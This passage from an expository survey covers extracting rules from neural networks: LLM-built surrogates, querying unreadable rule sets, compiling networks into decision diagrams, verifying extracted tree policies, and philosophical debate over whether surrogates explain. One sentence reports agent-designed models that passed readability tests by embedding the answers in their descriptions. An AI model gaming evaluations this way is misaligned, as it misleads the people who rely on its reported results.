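GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68. It missed the reversed risk factor with the smallest effect in all three runs. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws. They had designed it for these kinds of flaw and given it a list of known risk factors, but their prompt to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds of problem to look for.

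The language model reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these failed reports described something real but small, typically a minor step in a tree-based model. In 15% of the checkable reports, the program couldn't find what was described in the model. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, such as two symptoms that together raise the risk more than expected. Only 11% of these held in later patients, against 6% for random pairs. A faithful surrogate also reproduces the noise that a model has learned, so anyone who wants to learn about strokes from it needs to check it against new data.

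### Cheaper to write, but not shorter

A typical audit took GPT-6 Astra 16 minutes and 12 calls to its calculation tool. Using the model mainly saved human work, since it needed no script and could choose its own terms and tests. Once someone has designed a program to fit the analyst's formula or search for known kinds of flaw, the program can run very quickly. In the companion study, a scripted search found a biased subgroup in under a second, though less precisely than GPT-6 Astra did.

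The surrogates did not become easier to read. GPT-6 Astra's had a median of 128 terms, three times as many as the analyst's, and Liu and Yang concede that such a formula is "not an account that a clinician reads at a glance". Explaining even one patient's prediction requires adding up every term that applies, whereas a decision tree requires only the tests on one path.

The study also doesn't show whether the language model improved the trade-off between fidelity and size. An $R^2$ of 0.959 with 42 terms and one of 0.976 with 128 could both lie on the same trade-off curve. To test this, someone would have to ask GPT-6 Astra for 42 terms or let a standard fitting program use 128.

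Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, searched for better combinations of predictive performance and readability, with language models as the readers. They had coding agents design new kinds of prediction model and measured readability by whether a language model could answer questions about each model's behavior from a printed description. One design, HingeEBM, passed 71% of the held-out tests, while TabPFN, a tabular foundation model that predicted only slightly better, passed 17%.

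HingeEBM's description is simpler than the model, because it prints one slope for an input where the model uses a bent line. Some other designs scored well on the original tests by including the answers in their descriptions, and did much worse on new questions. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score reflects what people can understand.

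## Using a rule set that nobody can read

GPT-6 Astra's 128-term surrogates, the 190-state machine for a sentence-processing network and the 12,802 rules for the income network all closely match the original models, but few people would learn much from reading any of them in full. Jacobsson argued in 2006 that such a rule set can still be worth extracting because a computer can search it to answer a specific question, or query. He objected to requiring every rule set to be comprehensible, since nobody knows before extraction whether the system has a short description.

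### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Some systems have no description that is both short and faithful. Anyone who insists on short rules for them has to accept unfaithful ones.
2. Scientists already rely on models that they can't comprehend as a whole, because they can put questions to the model and understand the answers.
3. A model is useful in this way if it answers questions more cheaply than the system it describes.
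4. A faithful rule set that is too long to read is therefore useful if a computer can cheaply get answers from it.

Some systems clearly lack a short, faithful description in a given rule language. Describing the 21-input unit takes 352,716 plain rules, and no finite-state machine can match a chaotic variable exactly.

Jacobsson argues that scientists already work with incomprehensible models, and gives the example of a simulation of the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, which might have millions of variables that affect one another nonlinearly. A researcher can't grasp the whole simulation, but can ask whether a certain magnetic field would keep the plasma stable and understand the answer "Yes, in 90% of the cases". Jacobsson adds that the simulation has to be accurate about the relevant physics. The equivalent requirement for a rule set is fidelity to the network on the inputs the question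 concerns.

His other example shows how a model saves work. Someone has measured 1,000 earthworms and found a mean length of 15 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. An angler needs ten worms longer than 20 cm and can dig up ten worms a minute. If the lengths follow a normal distribution, about one worm in 20 is longer than 20 cm, since that length is 1.67 standard deviations above the mean. The angler should expect to dig up about 200 worms, which takes 20 minutes. Without the model, the angler could estimate the time only by digging, preferably more than once.

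The answer depends on the worms' lengths being normally distributed, which Jacobsson acknowledges is an assumption. Given only the mean and standard deviation, the share of worms above 20 cm could be anything from zero to 26%, so the digging could take four minutes or never end. The 1,000 measurements would narrow this range, but the model does not retain them. A rule set has a similar risk whenever it covers inputs that nobody has run through the network.

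Observing a network also takes less time than digging for earthworms. A network usually processes an input in a fraction of a second, so a rule set saves no time if the question is what the network does with one particular patient. It can save a great deal of time if the question covers many inputs, such as whether the network ever outputs a refusal for a certain kind of applicant. Sixty yes-or-no variables have about $10^{18}$ combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take over 36,000 years.

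Jacobsson lists queries of this kind for the machines that CrySSMEx extracts from recurrent networks. One finds the input sequences that lead from one state to another without passing through a third. Another finds the inputs most likely to produce a given output within ten steps. He also wanted queries whose answer is a smaller machine, for instance one that predicts only whether the next letter is a vowel or a consonant. People could then read the smaller machine and keep the faithful one for other questions.

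### Questions that nobody understands

Jacobsson raises an objection to his own argument. Some questions and answers may also be beyond human comprehension, and they may be the most important ones. He concedes that querying a model only postpones the problem of incomprehensibility, but replies that a query can be useful even if no person understands it. For example, in each round CrySSMEx in effect queries its latest machine to find out where it is most uncertain, then uses the answer to build a better machine.

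The reply shows that programs can use such queries, but it doesn't help a person who is responsible for a network and has to decide what to check. Still, a simple question is often enough to find something that nobody would have thought of. The tester of the email network could discover that it accepted "25.net" just by asking whether it accepted any invalid address.

A more common difficulty is that people understand a question but cannot express it in terms of the rule set's conditions. For example, if a self-driving car's network takes images as input, the rules extracted from it may refer only to the brightness of individual pixels. To check whether the car ever fails to brake for a pedestrian, someone must first define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

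### Programs that choose their own tests

Jacobsson proposed two kinds of program that would themselves generate many of the questions. The first, the Empirical Machine, would extract a model of a system, find the model's weakest point, run new tests on the system at that point and extract a better model.

CrySSMEx works from a fixed record, so it can't choose new inputs to test. Its machines also don't show whether a transition is supported by a thousand observations or only one. An Empirical Machine would count the observations of each transition, then choose input sequences that produce the rare transitions more often. It would also try inputs that the network had never received in a given state, and look for sequences on which the current machine was most likely to fail.

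Many of these tests, however, would be irrelevant to the network's normal use. A network that predicts strings of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s may behave in complicated ways when it receives the letters in another order. An Empirical Machine would record this behavior, and the model would grow with every gap it filled.

Jacobsson's program looked for the places with the least evidence and would keep testing for as long as it ran. Weiss and colleagues later built a similar program that looks for places where its two approximate machines differ, and stops when the two match.

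The second proposal, the Popperian Machine, is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific statements must be refutable by observation. It would look for statements about a population of systems, such as all the networks trained on one task. The statements could come from a person, a learning program or chance. One of Jacobsson's examples is that every system in the population has a state to which the input *a* always leads. An Empirical Machine for each system would then try to refute the statement, first by searching its model of the system and then, if the model had gaps, by testing the system. A single exception would refute the statement, and the program could then try a narrower one that leaves out the exceptional system.

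Jacobsson's experiment with 100 counting networks shows why the new tests matter. The recorded data support the claim that 11 states are enough to describe any of these networks. A program that tried strings with more than ten *a*'s would probably have refuted this claim quickly, since some of the networks could handle such strings.

The Popperian Machine would favor universal and precise statements because these are the easiest to refute. "Everyone drinks coffee every day" is false if one person skips one day, while "at least 80% of people drink coffee on Mondays" allows many exceptions. Jacobsson expects such statements to be short as well. This partly answers his objection. Nobody would have to think of the right question in advance, and people could probably read the statements that survived. But a statement can be universal, precise and uninteresting, so someone would still have to pick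 out the important ones.

He also suggests comparing two networks by running both on the same inputs, recording at each step whether their outputs agree, and extracting a machine that predicts the disagreements. Recording one network's errors instead would produce a "grammar of mistakes". In *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) later learned models of complex environments and used them for a related purpose, differential testing, which looks for differences in how several agents behave.

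### Which questions are cheap

The third step of the argument requires cheap answers, and whether a query is cheap depends on the form of the rule set. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, use the example of recognizing a flower, the common hollyhock, from four yes-or-no features. Their definition is equivalent to two plain rules. A plant is a hollyhock if it has

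- deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves, or
- deciduous foliage, large flowers and a light green stem.

Suppose we want to know how many of the 16 possible combinations of features the rules classify as hollyhocks. The first rule covers four combinations and the second covers two, but one combination satisfies both, so the answer is five. Correcting for one overlap is easy, but with a thousand rules, any group of them might overlap, and no known method can count the combinations quickly in every case.

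A decision tree avoids this problem because each input reaches exactly one leaf. In a tree with *n* yes-or-no features, a leaf reached after *d* tests covers $2^{n-d}$ combinations. The hollyhock tree has two leaves for "yes", one after two tests and the other after four, which cover 4 and 1 combinations, again five in total. A computer only has to add up one number per leaf, however large the tree is.

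Plain rules also make some searches much easier than others. A program can find an input that gets the answer "yes" by picking any rule and satisfying its conditions, but to find one that gets "no", it has to break at least one condition in every rule. For example, the rule "if x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false, then yes" fails to fire exactly when "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" is true, which is a 3SAT clause. Finding an input that no rule covers therefore amounts to solving a 3SAT problem, so checking that a set of if-then rules covers every case is hard in general.

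The table compares four queries. "Easy" means that some method's running time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the description. "Hard" means that no such method exists unless one also exists for 3SAT. The diagrams in the last column are compact relatives of decision trees.

| Query | Network | Plain rules | Decision tree | Ordered decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an input that gets "yes" | Hard | Easy | Easy | Easy |
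| Find an input that gets "no" | Hard | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Count the inputs that get "yes" | Hard | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Check whether two descriptions always agree | Hard | Hard | Easy | Easy |

Audemard and colleagues examined nine queries and found that all of them are easy for decision trees. None is easy in general for plain rules, ordered rule lists, random forests or the two types of neural network they considered. One query is whether raising a single input can change the answer in the wrong direction. For example, if a bank grants a loan to an applicant with a modest income, it shouldn't refuse an otherwise identical applicant with a higher income. A program can check a tree for this by comparing every "grant" leaf with every "refuse" leaf to see whether a higher income alone could move an applicant from the first to the second. A tree with 1,000 leaves has at most 250,000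 such pairs.

Some long rule lists are easy to query because of their structure. NN2Rules keeps the features in a fixed order, so two of its rules can overlap only if one of them is redundant. A program can therefore count the positive cases for the income network by going through the 12,802 rules.

### Compiling a network into a form for queries

Logic researchers had reached a position close to Jacobsson's through work on knowledge compilation, in which a program spends a long time translating a set of logical statements into a form that makes later queries fast. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2011) distinguish forms meant for people to read and write from forms meant for computers to query. Most earlier researchers had implicitly expected one form to serve both purposes, but Darwiche and Marquis point out that the most powerful forms for queries are unsuitable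 for people. They recommend listing the required queries first, then choosing the most compact form that makes all of them easy to answer.

One widely used form is the ordered binary decision diagram. It works like a decision tree, except that it always tests the features in the same order and its branches can merge. Merging can save a lot of space. A tree for the 21-input unit that is on when at least 11 inputs are true has 705,432 leaves. The diagram only has to track how many of the inputs tested so far were true and how many were false. Until the answer is settled, each number is between 0 and 10, so the diagram needs only 11 × 11 = 121 tests.

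Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compile whole networks into such diagrams or into a more compact relative. Every input and every unit in these networks is either on or off, so each unit computes a logical function. One of their examples is a unit that is on when

$$1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \geq 0.52$$

The unit needs A or B if C is off, and both if C is on. Once the program has derived this rule, the decimals no longer matter. The program then builds a small logical circuit for each unit, connects the circuits in the same way as the units, and compiles the result.

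A single unit with *n* inputs can require a diagram whose size is on the order of $2^{n/2}$. If the weights are whole numbers, the size grows only with *n* times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold. Other weights can be truncated to a few digits and scaled up to whole numbers. This let Shi and colleagues move from dozens of features to hundreds, but the resulting diagram matches the network with truncated weights, which might behave differently from the original on inputs that put a unit very close to its threshold.

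The researchers used the compiled networks to measure robustness, defined as the smallest number of inputs that must change to change the network's answer. For networks in general, checking whether robustness exceeds a given number is co-NP-complete, but with an ordered diagram it takes time proportional to the diagram's size. Two networks trained on the same handwritten digits both had very high accuracy but very different average robustness. The researchers learned this from the compiled networks without having to read them, which makes it a good example of what Jacobsson had in mind. However, they averaged over every possible image, most of which look like random noise, so the networks might compare differently on real digits.

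*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) also uses decision diagrams to analyze the robustness of networks with on-off values. It first translates each block of the network into constraints on how many conditions in a set must hold, much like M-of-N rules.

For some networks, compilation into a decision diagram must take very long or produce a huge diagram, unless 3SAT is easier than most computer scientists believe. Deciding whether a network ever gives a certain output can be as hard as 3SAT, but the same question is easy to answer from a decision diagram. A program that could quickly turn any network into a small diagram could therefore be used to solve 3SAT quickly.

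Whether compiling the rules is worthwhile depends on how many questions people want to ask. If compilation takes an hour and cuts each query from ten minutes to three seconds, it saves time overall from the seventh query onward. For a single question, querying the network directly is often better. Vidal and Ferry describe how researchers use optimization programs to check trained models for robustness and fairness without extracting rules first.

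### Trees extracted for verification

Some researchers have extracted decision trees so that a computer can verify them. Most of this work concerns policies, which determine what a program does in each situation and are usually learned by trial and error. The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*.

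VIPER lets a tree control the system, for example by playing a game, and records what the network would have done in each situation. It adds these records to its training data, trains a new tree and repeats the process. An older method, DAGGER, does the same but gives all disagreements with the network equal weight, whereas VIPER gives more weight to situations in which the wrong action would do more harm.

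An example from Bastani and colleagues shows why fidelity can be a poor guide when the extracted policy is meant to replace the network. In a setting like a corridor, a door near the left end is worth 30 points and the right end is worth slightly less, but at least 29. The network goes left and takes the door. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network on 97% of steps, but it walks past the door and scores nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees on only 3% of steps but scores nearly as much as the network.

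For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a decision tree with 769 nodes that won every point. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to play equally well. The researchers then measured how much the inputs could vary in a given situation without changing the tree's action. A program calculated the distance from the situation to every leaf with a different action and took the shortest. This took just under three seconds for VIPER's tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAGGER's. A smaller rule set can therefore be faster for a computer to analyze, even when it is still too large for people to read.

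The researchers ran the same check on a neural network, using a verification program called Reluplex. In four situations it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and in the fifth it had found no answer after an hour. However, VIPER had imitated a different network, which played from images of the screen, while the tree and the network checked with Reluplex received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. The comparison shows that trees are quick to check, but the tree's results don't show how robust either network is.

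The researchers ran a stronger test on a simpler version of Pong, in which the paddle hits the ball against a wall. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 trial games. A verification program still found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers corrected the tree by adding one test at the top, then proved in under five seconds that it would never lose if the ball started in the upper half of the screen and moved fast enough vertically.

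The original network didn't make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues add that they have no way of knowing whether it makes others. The tree's error was not evidence of a fault in the network, and the proof for the corrected tree does not apply to the network. The proof is still valuable because the tree can control the paddle in the network's place.

Later work has mostly tried to make such trees smaller or easier to read. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents that act together. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for growing trees so deep that people can't follow their decisions. That is a problem for people who use the trees, but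 a computer can still verify them.

Kazhdan, Shams and Liò (2020), in *MARLeME*, recommend automated verification for extracted models that are too large to inspect by hand, and suggest replacing agents with their extracted models where safety is critical. One of their extracted models has 1,200 rules for driving a car out of a valley, one for each combination of 20 speed ranges, 20 position ranges and three actions. They didn't verify this model. It has only two inputs, so they could show all the car's decisions in a single picture.

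### When an answer also holds for the network

If the network remains in use and the rule set is only a surrogate for it, an answer from the rules helps only if it also holds for the network. When the two are exactly equivalent, every answer about outputs holds for both, including answers about the rarest inputs. Methods such as NN2Rules and the compilation of networks with on-off units achieve exact equivalence for small networks of particular kinds. This equivalence doesn't settle whether such a rule set explains the network.

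When the rules are not equivalent to the network, whether an answer about the rules can be checked on the network depends on the type of answer. If the answer is a specific input, such as an applicant whom the rules wrongly refuse, running the network once on that input shows whether it makes the same mistake. If the rules wrongly refuse no one, there is no such input to test, and the network may still wrongly refuse someone in a case where it differs from the rules.

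*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) builds on black-box checking, in which a program checks a requirement on an extracted machine and tests any violation it finds on the real system. If the system also violates the requirement, the question is settled. If it doesn't, the machine is wrong and the program can correct it. When the machine meets the requirement, the program has to search for other differences between the machine and the system, and finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

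Random testing can at least limit how common the differences are. Suppose we draw 3,000 inputs at random, after the rule set is finished, and the rules and the network agree on all of them. If they disagreed on a share *p* of inputs, the probability of this result would be

$$(1 - p)^{3000}$$

This is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, and smaller for any larger *p*. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rules and the network disagree on at most about 0.1% of inputs. In general, *n* tests without a disagreement give an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*. A program that tests a series of rule sets until one passes needs larger samples, since each new rule set has another chance to pass by luck.

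A limit of 0.1% on how often the rules and the network disagree is good enough for questions about overall frequencies. If the rules flag 2% of payments, the network flags between 1.9% and 2.1%. The limit is weaker for small groups, because all the disagreements could fall within one of them. The two could disagree on 10% of cases in a group that makes up 1% of payments, and on every case in a group that makes up 0.1%.

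The result also applies only to the distribution we drew the inputs from. If the 3,000 payments came from last year's customers, it may not hold for a new market or for payments that criminals design to avoid detection.

A low rate of disagreement between the rules and the network also doesn't rule out a dangerous exception. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations. If all are equally likely, a disagreement rate of 0.1% means that the rules and the network disagree on about 1,000 of them. Any one of these could be the dangerous exception that the query was meant to find. Ruling out even a single disagreement with 95% confidence would take about 3.1 million random tests, about three times as many as testing every combination once.

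Some methods can bound the error without random testing because they have access to the network's probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) does this for networks that generate a sequence one step at a time. The method follows the possible continuations from the start, drops those below a probability threshold and builds a finite probabilistic model from the rest. A verification program can then calculate, for example, how often the phases of a process come in the wrong order, and a theorem bounds the error in the answer.

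For example, if the dropped continuations have a total probability of 3%, and the order is wrong in retained sequences with a total probability of 10%, the true probability of a wrong order must lie between 10% and 13%. A lower threshold for dropping continuations would narrow this range but make the model larger.

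## Whether unreadable or inexact rules explain the network

A computer can search the 12,802 exact rules for the income network and find out whether the network ever does something it shouldn't. Philosophers disagree about whether such rules also explain the network, mainly because they disagree about whether people must be able to understand an explanation and whether it must be entirely true. People can't understand long exact rule sets, and short approximate ones aren't entirely true.

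### Explanations that nobody understands

In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that neural networks are already explainable, however complicated they are. They claim that, under each of four established accounts of scientific explanation, making an explanation more complex never stops it from being an explanation. They call this the indefeasibility thesis, and accept that added complexity can make an explanation worse.

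The oldest of the four accounts, which Hempel and Oppenheim proposed in 1948, treats an explanation as a deduction. To explain an event, one deduces it from particular facts and at least one general law. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract iron-containing metals and someone has put a magnet near the ball. Suppose that an event *x* follows from a law *L* and some facts *E*. We can replace *L* with a set of more detailed laws that together imply it, and *x* still follows:

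$$L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_n + E \;\Rightarrow\; x$$

For the ball, the detailed laws might cover magnetic force and motion. The argument is harder to follow, but it is still a valid deduction from laws.

The same step works for the unit that is on when at least 11 of its 21 inputs are true. That one-line law is equivalent to 352,716 plain rules. If exactly 11 inputs are true, we can still deduce that the unit is on from just one of those rules.

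In mechanistic accounts, an explanation describes parts and what they do. An explanation of how cells make proteins, for instance, describes how ribosomes bind to RNA and move along it. If biologists discover more molecules and steps, the description becomes harder to follow but still describes a mechanism. In a network, the parts are units and layers, which pass signals to one another. Erasmus and colleagues argue similarly for the other two accounts, which explain events by statistical laws and by causal processes.

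The thesis doesn't extend to false explanations. Erasmus and colleagues discuss an old example in which an explanation of why salt dissolves includes the irrelevant claim that a witch has put a spell on it. The deduction is still valid as long as it includes the law that all salt dissolves. But replacing that law with "only salt under a spell dissolves" leaves no explanation, because the new law is false. The thesis therefore supports long, exact rule sets but not short ones that are partly wrong.

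Erasmus and colleagues apply the thesis to a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. In clinical use, its classifications agreed with those of experts 90% of the time. Someone could explain one of these classifications by listing the image's pixel values, the network's structure and every weight, adding the rule that the output is the most probable category, and deducing the result.

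No radiologist would learn much from this list. Erasmus and colleagues reply that explanation and understanding are different things. To understand something, a person needs an explanation and must also meet a further condition that depends on the person. Philosophers disagree about this condition. Henk de Regt, for example, requires people to see roughly what follows from a theory without doing exact calculations. An explanation can therefore be too complex for someone to understand and still be an explanation.

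Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. An approximate interpretation replaces the network with a simpler function that has similar outputs, such as a TREPAN tree. An exact one replaces it with something equivalent in a more familiar form. But equivalence doesn't guarantee understanding, just as a person who understands an English sentence may not understand an accurate translation of it. Erasmus and colleagues add that as a tree grows to match a network more closely, it loses the benefit of being an approximation, and its only remaining benefit is that people may find trees more familiar than networks.

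### Whether these accounts fit neural networks

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the thesis is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if "explanation" means the causes themselves, known or unknown, since every output has causes. He argues that the thesis is false if it means that people can always give a true description of those causes.

He has two main objections to the deductive account. First, Hempel required laws to be general, but a list of weights consists of particular facts about one custom-made network. Second, nobody can verify the hidden-layer weights, because many different settings would perform equally well.

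The second objection is weak because a given network has only one setting of its weights, which anyone with the file can read, even though many settings may fit the training data. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider it the strange feature of their field that researchers know every weight exactly and still don't understand the network.

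The first objection is stronger, although it counts less against extracted rules than against weights. "The network refuses every applicant with features A and B" applies to any number of future applicants, so it resembles a law more than "weight 4,112 is 0.37" does. However, the rule concerns one network, and Hempel didn't allow laws to refer to particular things.

Páez also denies that networks contain mechanisms in the required sense, because the signals between units are numbers rather than physical quantities. The computer's circuits are physical, but he sees no way to match events in them to the operations in the hidden layers. This objection depends on a narrow idea of causation. Researchers routinely disable part of a network and observe how its outputs change. If a cause is something that people can manipulate to change an effect, these experiments provide good evidence of causes.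 Páez thinks a theory based on manipulation would suit networks better than the ones Erasmus and colleagues chose.

Páez's most relevant objection for rule extraction is that all four accounts explain individual events, whereas a rule set describes a network's behavior in general. Someone could explain a single decision by using the rule set as a template and inserting one applicant's details. Páez rejects this option because, in his view, surrogates are always false, and Erasmus and colleagues require explanations to be true. But the rules that NN2Rules extracts hold for every possible input, so they are entirely true and each can serve as a premise in a sound deduction.

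### Whether an explanation needs an audience

Pragmatists believe that what counts as an explanation depends partly on who it is for. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, treats explanations as acts of communication that give a particular audience information about causal patterns to help them understand something. On this view, a rule set might explain the network to an engineer but not to a loan applicant, and it explains nothing if nobody can follow it.

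Erasmus and colleagues respond that people can choose different explanations for different audiences without making the audience part of the definition of explanation. The dispute is partly about words. Both sides agree that the mammogram network's weights don't help a radiologist, but disagree about whether to call them an explanation.

Páez would rather ask whether people understand the network than argue about the word "explanation". He judges understanding by whether they can predict the network's outputs, work out how different inputs would change them, or fix the network when it goes wrong. An advantage of this approach is that researchers can test for these abilities.

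It is less clear how the test applies to a person with a computer. An engineer with a search program can answer many questions about the income network from its 12,802 rules. If this were enough for understanding, anyone who could run a network would already understand it to some degree, since running it on a changed input shows exactly what the change does. To avoid this result, we have to require that people can do some of the reasoning themselves. By that standard, the engineer knows many facts about the network but doesn't understand it as a whole. Jacobsson's argument for querying unreadable rule sets doesn't depend on this kind of understanding.

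### What exact rules add to the weights

If the weights already explain the network, a long exact rule set provides a second explanation, which is worth having only if it makes something easier.

A rule set too large to read as a whole can still make individual decisions easier to explain. A rule for the income network has at most nine conditions, whereas getting the same answer from the weights means calculating the output of every hidden unit. Erasmus and colleagues call an interpretation local if it covers only some of the cases that the original explanation covers, so the rule set can provide thousands of readable local interpretations.

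These rules leave out how the network reached its decision. They lack what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, a strict form of internal fidelity in which the explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Suppose two people correctly calculate 15 × 14, one by adding fourteen 15s and the other by adding 150 and 60. A rule that predicts both answers doesn't distinguish between their methods.

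Decompositional rules about hidden units may match the network's intermediate steps, but NN2Rules removes the hidden units from its final list of rules. That list is therefore less informative about the mechanism than the weights are, though its rules are arguably better premises for deductions because they are more general and make each deduction shorter.

The indefeasibility thesis thus gives only limited support to unreadable rule sets. Under the thesis, they are not too complex to be explanations, but neither is the network. The benefits of extracting the rules are practical, such as getting a short reason for each decision or a quick answer to a query.

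### Rudin's objection to inexact rules

Cynthia Rudin objects to the other end of the trade-off, where the rules are readable but only approximately right. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote in 2019, in a passage that Páez quotes. She reasons that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equal to it, making the original unnecessary. She concludes that people should use simple models instead of black-box models for high-stakes decisions, and argues that simple models are often about as accurate.

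Exact rule sets show that an explanation doesn't have to be wrong. But if the exact rules are short, they can replace the network, as "at least 11 of the 21" can replace the unit it describes, and if they are long, people can't read them as a whole. A readable surrogate for a network that people still need will therefore usually be wrong somewhere.

Fleisher examines a related argument, which he calls the rationalization objection:

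1. Surrogates work differently from the networks they describe.
2. They don't match those networks perfectly.
3. A surrogate with both of these flaws probably doesn't provide much understanding.

He accepts the first two statements and rejects the third, because many successful scientific models have the same flaws. The ideal gas law assumes that gas molecules don't interact, which is false. Biologists have explained why vampire bats share food with a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Such deliberate falsehoods are called idealizations, and Fleisher describes three ways in which they help people understand:

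- They make the model simple enough to follow.
- They can indicate that something doesn't matter. The gas law leaves out interactions between molecules, which have little effect at low pressure.
- They can direct attention to one pattern among many. The bat model ignores other influences on evolution in order to show the long-term benefits of sharing.

His main example is LIME, a method that approximates a network's behavior near a single input with a weighted sum of features. Its developers used it on a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies, and found that the classifier was relying on snow in the background. The weighted sum revealed this fault even though it was a false description of how the classifier worked.

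This defense applies only partly to short rule sets. They are simple and concentrate on a few features. But physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes unreliable at high pressure, while users of a rule set normally don't know where it fails. They would need separate estimates of fidelity for different kinds of input, like those Johansson and colleagues calculated for each leaf of a tree. Fleisher also says that his three benefits are only evidence of a good idealization, and that a model must also make accurate predictions.

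Fleisher's reply does not undermine Rudin's practical advice either. Even if an inexact surrogate provides some understanding, a bank that could get the same accuracy from a simple model would have little reason to use a network and a surrogate. Fleisher agrees that the simple model is preferable there. He defends surrogates for tasks such as image recognition and translation, where many developers believe that simple models are much less accurate.

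### Telling idealization from deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone isn't the problem, but argues that only some falsehoods are acceptable idealizations. In 2021 the Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms traveled much further. This assumption saved computing time but put too much of the blame on farms, and the model no longer makes it.

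She proposes checking a surrogate in four stages:

1. **Purpose.** What is the surrogate for, and is that purpose appropriate?
2. **Type of idealization.** What kinds of distortion does it allow, and why are they justified?
3. **Tests.** Does the surrogate pass tests that reflect this justification?
4. **Presentation.** Do the people who see it know what it is for and what its limits are?

For the second stage, Sullivan mostly considers minimalist idealization, which allows a model to leave out or distort only what makes no difference to the result. She suggests three possible tests for it:

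| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Map | The surrogate and the network give the same output for every input. |
| Elimination | The network's output stays the same without the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. |
| Probability | One of the other tests holds with a probability above some threshold. |

The map test requires 100% fidelity. With a probability threshold, it requires only a minimum level of fidelity, which researchers already measure. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had used the elimination test. She concludes that LIME and other leading methods often fail as minimalist idealizations. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time.

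In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez discusses surrogates simple enough for non-experts, such as short rule lists and small decision trees, and doubts that they are idealizations. Scientists use some idealizations temporarily and remove them as computers improve, but removing all the simplifications from a surrogate would leave the original network. Other idealizations keep only the factors that make a difference. Páez argues that surrogates don't fit this description either, because a network often has many equally good surrogates that use different features.

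He therefore treats these surrogates as tools whose value lies in helping people use and manipulate the network. He requires that they approximate the network reasonably well and that researchers test whether users can interpret them.

One of his examples doesn't clearly meet the first condition. Jung and colleagues used data on past cases to create a checklist for deciding which defendants to release before trial. The checklist used only age and previous failures to appear in court, but its decisions were as good as those of random forests with 64 features. This shows that a simple model can replace a complex one, as Rudin recommends, but not that the checklist describes how the forests make their decisions.

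### A short rule that hides discrimination

A hypothetical bank uses a network that approves loans for applicants who earn more than $30,000, except that members of a protected group must earn more than $40,000. Someone extracts a single rule from the network, which approves all applicants who earn more than $30,000 and refuses everyone else. The protected group makes up 10% of applicants. Both inside and outside the group, 20% of applicants earn between $30,000 and $40,000.

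The rule is wrong only about group members in that income range, who make up 2% of all applicants, so its fidelity is 98%. It is also very easy to understand, so it would probably meet both of Páez's conditions. Although Páez says that examiners want to know whether a system uses unlawful criteria, neither condition requires a surrogate to show this.

The rule has two of Fleisher's three benefits, since it is simple and directs attention to income, which does matter. The third becomes a harm, because the rule leaves out group membership and so wrongly suggests that membership makes no difference.

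Sullivan's map test rejects the rule, because its fidelity is below 100%. But with a threshold of 95%, the rule passes. The elimination test gives a clearer result. A network needs a value for every input, so instead of removing group membership we can switch it and leave income unchanged:

| Applicant | Network | Short rule | Network after switching membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group member, $25,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
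| Group member, $35,000 | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Non-member, $35,000 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Group member, $45,000 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

Switching an applicant's group membership changes the decision for everyone who earns between $30,000 and $40,000, or 20% of applicants. That is ten times the share on which the rule and the network disagree. Fidelity does not reflect most of these cases because it compares outputs only for applicants' actual group membership, and the rule matches the network for the non-members, who benefit from the discrimination.

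Whether the rule is deceptive also depends on how the bank uses it. The rule gives a correct reason for refusing the group member who earns $25,000, since the network would have refused anyone with that income. But if the bank adds that an income of $32,000 would be enough, that is false, because this applicant would need more than $40,000. Fleisher argues that the reasons a bank gives for refusing a loan must be true.

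Sullivan would let a bank leave race or gender out of advice about what an applicant could change, as long as the bank doesn't present the advice as an explanation of the model's decision. In this example, leaving out group membership makes even the advice wrong.

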